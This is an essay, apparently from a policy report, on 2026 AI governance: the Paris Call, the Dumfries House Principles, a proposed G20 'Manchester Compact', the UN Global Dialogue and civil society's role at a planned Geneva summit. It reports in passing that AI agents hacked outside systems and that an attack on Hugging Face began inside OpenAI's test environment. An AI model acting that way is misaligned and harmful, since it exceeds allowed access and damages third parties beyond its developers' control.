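In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch version, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version has the same sentence without "verification". Canada seems to have posted its text about an hour before France did, so someone may have added the word late in the Paris negotiations. The difference could equally be a clerical error, and nobody has said who wanted the word.

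Much of the Call resembles what safety researchers had been asking for, such as independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and attention to loss of control. But governments had good reasons of their own to want these things after a summer in which AI agents hacked outside systems. The declaration refers throughout to policy makers, researchers and developers. It doesn't name a role for civil society, though the four groups presumably count as researchers.

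Shared limits are the most likely example of a proposal that failed, since CeSIA had campaigned for them and the Call has none. This is still a guess, because it isn't public whether anyone raised them in the talks.

In the Dumfries House Principles, the concern for the environment is the best candidate for an outsider's influence. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026) describes the principles as "environmentally conscious", whereas neither the Paris Call nor the White House accord deals with AI's effect on the environment. The King has campaigned on the environment for decades, and his interest probably contributed to the difference. If so, the King, as host, was the outsider with the most influence.

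The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the talks but did not say what the disagreement was about. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the palace that companies should not build AI as a "fully autonomous, or conscious entity" that might escape human control. The foundation, by contrast, lists AI's ultimate form among the questions the principles can't resolve, so that may have been one of the points of disagreement.

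Confidential talks let executives admit doubts that they would never express in front of rivals' lawyers, and secrecy seems to have made nuclear inspections franker too. The organisers could have protected that candour and still published a list of participants and, without attribution, the main rejected proposals. Without such a record, a civil society group that took part can't show its members what it achieved, and critics can't tell whether it was there to give advice or only for appearances.

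### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take the same themes to a larger group of countries. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain hoped to bring international norms on AI to the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

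The Paris Call already covers the first three subjects. The main thing the G20 could add is its membership, which includes the United States and China. The negotiation would be difficult because the G20 works by consensus and the White House has rejected global governance of AI. The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, but that declaration required little of its signatories, and a compact that every G20 member accepts could easily require just as little.

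Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in December. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

#### The case for principles first

Most of the leading developers are American, and Britain is a small part of their market. If Britain imposed strict duties alone, companies might release their models there late or not at all, and British users would lose access while the risks from abroad stayed the same. Companies would also face different tests and reporting forms in each country. Signatories in Paris agreed on the need for a "predictable regulatory framework", which is easier to achieve if governments settle the main terms together before they legislate.

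Some safety campaigners also put international agreement first. In a press release about a call for worldwide "red lines", CeSIA (2025) argued that fragmented national efforts would not be enough to manage a technology that crosses borders. But CeSIA wants an agreement that binds governments and sets limits for every developer, so its argument supports a treaty much more than it supports waiting for another voluntary text.

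#### The case for a bill now

Britain tried this order after the Bletchley summit, when it relied on the testing agreement instead of a bill. Three years later, the AI Security Institute still can't compel a company to share a model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. A legal duty in Britain to share them would have given the companies a strong reason to decline, since Washington had made only a request, though it might also have put them in an awkward position between the two governments.

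Laws can also spread without a treaty, as California's did to New York and Illinois. Companies based anywhere in the world must follow the EU's rules if they want European customers. A government that has already legislated can bring a working example to the G20, and its law stays in force if the talks fail.

The fear of driving companies away is a reasonable objection to a heavy licensing scheme but a weak one to a short bill that gives the institute a right to test models and requires companies to report serious incidents, since the largest developers already accept both in some form elsewhere. Britain could pass such a bill in 2027 while negotiating the compact. It also promised in Paris to give whistleblowers a confidential channel and protection from retaliation. Keeping that promise may well require a change in British law, but it doesn't depend on the consent of any other G20 member.

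## The UN dialogue of 2026, the Geneva summit of 2027 and the case for civil society

At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, civil society groups could submit papers, register to attend, ask to speak and apply to co-chair a session. But governments negotiated nothing there, and the meeting could not bind anyone. The Geneva summit of 2027 is more likely than the Dialogue to produce company pledges. Civil society groups have asked its Swiss hosts for a say in the agenda and a way to check what companies and governments promise.

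### How groups took part in the UN Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, and it is due to meet every year. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 3,000 people from 163 countries attended the first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, puts the number above 4,200. The UN also counted more than 1,000 "stakeholder entities", which include companies and universities as well as civil society.

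| Way of taking part | What a group could do | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Written input | Comment on the agenda by 30 April | Governments could ignore it |
| Attendance | Seek accreditation and register by 25 June | Nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity |
| Floor remarks | Sign up in advance to speak in a thematic discussion | The four discussions ran two at a time |
| Co-chairing | Apply to run a discussion alongside a government | Companies could apply too |
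| Plenary sessions | Speak in the mixed sessions | Ministers, companies and international bodies shared the time |

Written input was the most open of these, and the UN received 1,532 submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This is some evidence that governments meeting alone would have set a different agenda.

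Speaking time was scarcer. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists three and a half hours of plenary time for government statements and two and a half hours for the mixed sessions. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international civil society network, gave a keynote address (APC, 2026) in the closing session. The four thematic discussions ran two at a time, so an organisation that could afford to send only one person missed at least two of them.

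Each thematic discussion had one co-chair from a government and one from the "stakeholders". The stakeholder co-chair for the discussion on AI's opportunities and implications was a co-founder of the company Yellow.ai, according to the UN transcript, *AI opportunities and implications*. In its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), the Global South Alliance had asked the organisers to separate civil society from other non-state participants, because the two "do not hold equivalent power, access, or influence". The Alliance also asked them to explain how they chose participants.

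Distance and cost kept some groups away. The co-chairs' letter inviting organisations to register is dated 20 May (United Nations, 2026), less than seven weeks before the meeting, which left little time to raise money and get a visa. Selected participants from developing countries received help with travel. The UN lists the ASEAN Foundation, the Slovak foreign ministry and two German political foundations as the contributors.

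### What five coalitions found

On 31 July, five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the Dialogue an important start, but said that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, that human rights came up much more in some discussions than in others, and that civil society groups had few chances to talk directly with governments.

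The lack of direct exchange was predictable. In April, six organisations had warned the organisers against "one-way speech delivery formats", according to Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026). For the next Dialogue, the coalitions asked for more active chairing, help with visas, a fair share of plenary speaking roles, and a way to contribute for people who can't attend or don't get a chance to speak. They also wanted the secretariat to confirm speakers and to stop changing panels in the last two weeks, which suggests it had made such late changes in July.

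Their substantive demands went much further than any summit pledge. They wanted companies and governments to assess how AI systems affect human rights and the environment before harm occurs, and they wanted tests of trustworthiness that don't depend on measures chosen by the vendor. They also asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on, among other things, biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and systems that meaningfully help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

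The UN's outline of the co-chairs' summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights with particular attention to children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include a ban. The co-chairs were describing the discussion and could not have imposed one, but the outline also doesn't suggest that governments were close to agreeing on one.

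Groups that want human rights at the centre of a global agreement are asking for one of the things on which governments differ most. The coalitions called human rights law "the essential framework for consensus", which looks optimistic as a prediction about governments. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, which represents developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law, but the theme that recurred across governments was access to AI.

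Aneja and Gupta, of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, and that the UN has no legal authority to turn another discussion into enforceable commitments. They also regret the absence of the United States. The UN did collect more than 350 "commitments, announcements and initiatives" on a website, but it is unclear from that total how many were new or who will check them.

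### What groups want from the Geneva summit

On 6 May 2026, more than 65 people from five regions met online to discuss the next AI summit. The Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi ran the workshop with Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) sets out the workshop's three main requests about how the summit should work. Most participants came from outside industry, but companies and governments also took part, so the requests do not come purely from civil society.

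Civil society groups wanted a formal role in setting the agenda. Hickok and colleagues write that hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but still largely exclude it from decisions about the meeting's purpose. The North American group at the workshop asked whether Switzerland could create a mechanism for civil society to help set the agenda and explain how it used each contribution. A host that had to give reasons for rejecting a proposal would find it harder to consult people merely for show.

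Participants most consistently asked for a dedicated travel fund and active help with visas, since the organisations closest to AI's effects can rarely afford to travel to Geneva. They also wanted remote participation across time zones and key sessions in languages other than English. The second UN Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and the Swiss were aiming to hold the Geneva summit in the second quarter of the same year, so a small organisation may have to pay for two expensive trips within weeks.

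Finally, participants wanted a public register that lists a named owner and a deadline for each commitment, as well as reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. They discussed several models, including the "traffic-light" tracking of recommendations from the UN's regular reviews of each country's human rights record. The Asian group proposed that anyone making a commitment at the summit should state at the time who will review it.

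The register is the easiest of the three requests to meet and probably the most useful. Partnership on AI has already volunteered to track summit commitments, but a non-profit can't make a company name the person responsible or set a date. The host can ask for both before it lets a company announce a pledge at the summit. The register would still carry no penalty for broken pledges. It also wouldn't fix vague wording, since a company could enter a promise to "advance" safety and report every year that it had done so.

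### What the Swiss hosts have said

At the May workshop, the Swiss officials said the format, date and scope of the summit were still open. They wanted it to be inclusive, to bring in people and companies from the Global South, and to involve international organisations based in Geneva, such as the International Labour Organization and the Red Cross. They also wanted to avoid duplicating the UN Dialogue.

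Most promisingly, the officials said they hoped to provide continuity for the series and were considering how to make it more permanent. Previous hosts largely started afresh. The officials also said that the United Arab Emirates and Japan were interested in hosting later summits. If the Swiss settled the next host before their own summit, that country could take over a register of commitments along with the role of host.

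The officials had come partly to listen, and at the workshop they did not promise the groups a travel fund, a seat on an agenda committee or a register.

### Why groups outside industry should shape the outcome

The case for giving these groups influence, and not just seats, rests on four claims: they have no commercial stake in the result, they know about harms that are already happening, they can monitor pledges afterwards, and they make the outcome more legitimate. The Centre for Communication Governance and the Global Network Initiative (2026) made a similar case to the UN, citing expertise, accountability and legitimacy. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

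#### Freedom from a commercial stake

A company that helps write a safety pledge is writing rules for itself. Its rivals aren't neutral either, since they may want to burden a competitor or avoid a precedent that could hurt them later. When OpenAI appeared to depart from its own safety framework in February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project made the public accusation. Although the Midas Project may have been wrong about what the framework required, it had no model of its own to sell.

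Many groups have closer ties to industry than this. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, helps lead MAP-AI, one of the five coalitions that assessed the UN Dialogue. There is no sign that this softened the coalitions' report, in which they demand binding standards of accountability across the industry. But non-profits vary in how independent they are from industry, so a host can't assume a group is independent just because it is a non-profit.

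#### Knowledge of existing harms

The IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argues that excluded people "carry knowledge about harms", including harms that particular corporate practices cause. The best example from the summits is the Paris pledge on workers who label training data. Partnership on AI says the pledge drew on its guidelines, and few ministers would have thought of those workers unprompted. At the online workshop in May, African participants also raised the collection of data from communities that had not consented.

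Outside groups know a lot about what happens to people who use AI, work on it or live with its decisions, but they usually learn about failures inside a laboratory after everyone else does. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, began inside OpenAI's test environment, where no rights group or union could have seen it coming. Even if Aneja and Gupta are right that the harms are already well documented, governments have a reason to invite the reports' writers rather than just read the reports. A government can easily leave a report unread, but someone in the room can object when a draft ignores it.

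#### Ability to monitor pledges

Civil society's record is strongest in checking whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. Without METR, the Midas Project and SaferAI, the public would barely know that several companies never published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

Monitors without legal powers see only what companies choose to show them, as the Brennan Center found with the Munich election accord. They don't strictly need a seat at the summit, since anyone can read a published framework, but a seat would let them object to a promise that nobody could check. An experienced monitor would probably have asked how detailed the usage statistics in the New Delhi pledge had to be.

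#### Legitimacy

People are more likely to accept an agreement if those it affects had some part in it. Some groups can claim to represent those affected, such as the International Trade Union Confederation, which signed the protest letter before Bletchley and speaks for millions of workers. Most research institutes and advocacy groups have no such members, and the civil society participants at Bletchley admitted that they could not speak for everyone affected. The five coalitions found that representation was also incomplete at the UN, with too few women and Indigenous Peoples even though over 1,000 organisations were present.

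Together, the four claims support letting groups propose agenda items, comment on drafts and check the results, but not giving them a veto. Only the claim to legitimacy could justify a veto, and it is the weakest of the four for most organisations.

### Evidence from other treaties

The AI summits are too recent, and their drafts too secret, to show how much influence civil society groups can have. Older negotiations offer better evidence. *NGO Diplomacy* (2008), edited by the political scientists Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell, uses a common method to study several environmental negotiations. Because attendance and activity alone did not count as influence, researchers compared what groups had asked for with governments' statements, the drafts and the final text, and interviewed people who had been there. They then traced whether negotiators had used what the groups told them, and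 considered what would probably have happened without the groups.

The results varied. In the talks on the UN convention against desertification, adopted in 1994, groups had high influence, and their emphasis on involving local communities became part of the text. In the talks on the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, their influence was moderate. Environmental groups wanted industrial countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. They affected the debate, but governments agreed on a cut of only about 5 per cent by 2008–2012 and allowed emissions trading, which many of the groups had opposed.

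A plausible reason for the difference is that cutting emissions threatened several major industries, while involving local communities threatened none. Hosts of AI summits have similarly adopted requests for research and public-interest projects so far, but not requests that would have restrained companies. If the comparison holds, a stronger role at the Geneva summit would help civil society groups more with the register of commitments than with shared limits on dangerous models.

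Campaigners often prefer the example of landmines. Speakers at an event during the UN Dialogue used it to show how smaller states and civil society can contain an extreme risk together, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price traced how governments' positions changed during the landmine campaign. Campaigners publicised the injuries, linked mines to existing rules against indiscriminate weapons, and made governments justify keeping them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a ban. The campaign has since published regular reports on whether countries comply, and groups now propose similar monitoring for AI.

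But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and in 2025 five European countries began to leave it because they feared Russia. The ban still protected many people, because most of the countries where mines were killing civilians could join. An AI agreement without the United States and China, however, would leave out most of the companies that build frontier models.

### What critics say about civil society

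Nobody elected these groups or the company executives who sit beside presidents at the summits, but the executives are there because only they can promise what their companies will do. A group that wants to speak for the public needs some other basis for taking part. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposes involving the public directly, since people around the world want to take part in the debate. That would answer the objection that the groups are unelected better than inviting more organisations would, although a panel of citizens that meets for a few weekends can't follow a company's conduct for years.

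Groups also disagree with each other. Three days before the Dialogue, two of the five coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, used their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global* (2026) to call for an approach to AI led by the Global South. CeSIA, the French safety organisation, mainly wants shared limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Aneja and Gupta doubt that wider access to AI is always desirable, while many governments and some groups treat it as the main goal.

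Despite these disagreements, the five coalitions agreed on a joint report within 24 days, partly by including nearly everything, from mineral extraction to deepfakes, without saying what mattered most. A government that receives such a list can grant the easiest request and claim to have listened. Groups would have more influence if they agreed on two or three priorities before each summit, even though this would disappoint some members.

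Funding is a more awkward subject, because organisations that don't sell anything depend on donors, and a donor can influence which harms a group studies without asking it to change what it writes. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, for example, helped pay for travel to the UN Dialogue and organised discussion around it. This was not improper, and the public knows about the travel money because the General Assembly's resolution requires the UN to publish such contributions. Switzerland could copy this rule and extend it to make every organisation with a formal role disclose its main funders and any income from AI companies.

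The last common complaint is that more participants make agreement slower and weaker. The EU's code of practice had many participants and came out late, but it contains more checkable duties than any summit pledge. Small confidential talks have produced both the White House timetable for hiring auditors, which has firm dates, and the Dumfries House Principles, which are too vague to break. In New Delhi, a huge crowd attended, but companies and governments settled the pledges, so civil society can't be blamed for their weakness. These cases are too few and too different to show that small groups produce firmer promises.

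### Small meetings or large ones

The most developed proposal on format is in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo that Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Oxford Martin School before the Paris summit. They recommend splitting each summit into two tracks, in which a core group would deal with the risks and governance of advanced AI and a larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The core group might consist of the European Union and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India and Britain, with leading AI companies as participants or observers.

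They reason that a smaller group can reach firmer agreements, while a universal one is more legitimate but tends to dilute its conclusions. They cite David Victor's work on climate cooperation as evidence that large groups have difficulty agreeing. That work concerns the number of countries, each of which has interests to protect and may refuse to sign. Three or four civil society advisers could not block a text, so the argument for limiting the number of countries does not justify excluding the advisers.

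The memo gives companies a larger role than other non-state groups. Velasco and colleagues would include companies in the core track because companies develop the technology. They say that civil society brings "essential perspectives" and suggest including it through working groups and affiliated events, but they reserve no place for it in the core track. Under this design, the organisations that have spent years checking safety frameworks could end up discussing AI's benefits while companies and governments discuss safety separately. Some of the memo's contributors work at Google DeepMind and others at safety organisations, and not all of them endorsed every recommendation.

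Hickok and colleagues want the opposite, "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. This would end the separation, but ministers may then do their real bargaining in private. A workable compromise would keep the core group small, give experienced monitors a few of its seats, and publish drafts early enough for everyone else to object.

Velasco and colleagues also make three useful proposals for continuity: a small permanent staff, a multi-year plan, and technical meetings between summits to track progress on earlier commitments. They warn that a steering committee doesn't work if its non-governmental members are "merely token participants".

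### Who decides which groups qualify

If a few organisations are to have real influence, someone has to choose them, and so far the host has usually done so. A host can pick groups unlikely to embarrass it. It can also widen the category, as Britain did at Bletchley when it counted universities and civil society together. The submission from the Centre for Communication Governance and Global Network Initiative also defines civil society to include academics, researchers and technical experts, some of whom may have company funding.

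A "record on trustworthy AI" sounds like a fair test, but it favours well-funded technical organisations in rich countries. A union of data workers may never have published a paper on AI safety, yet it knows things about the industry that METR does not. The test should depend on what the group is there to do:

| Role | A reasonable test | Who would often fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking pledges | Published assessments, with a method others can repeat and a record of correcting mistakes | Groups that mainly campaign |
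| Reporting harms | Documented cases and direct contact with the people affected | Laboratories that only test models |
| Representing people | Members who can choose and remove the leaders | Most research institutes |

Velasco and colleagues suggest criteria for countries that want to join the core group, with periodic reviews, and the same method could work for organisations. The host could publish its criteria, let coalitions nominate candidates and have a panel from several regions choose among them. The host should also publish its reasons for refusing anyone. Companies should have no vote on who monitors them, for the same reason that they should not choose their own auditors.

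Such a procedure takes months. If the Swiss hold the summit in the second quarter of 2027 as planned, they would need to announce the criteria early that year. Otherwise, the groups that most need visas and travel grants will again be unable to attend.
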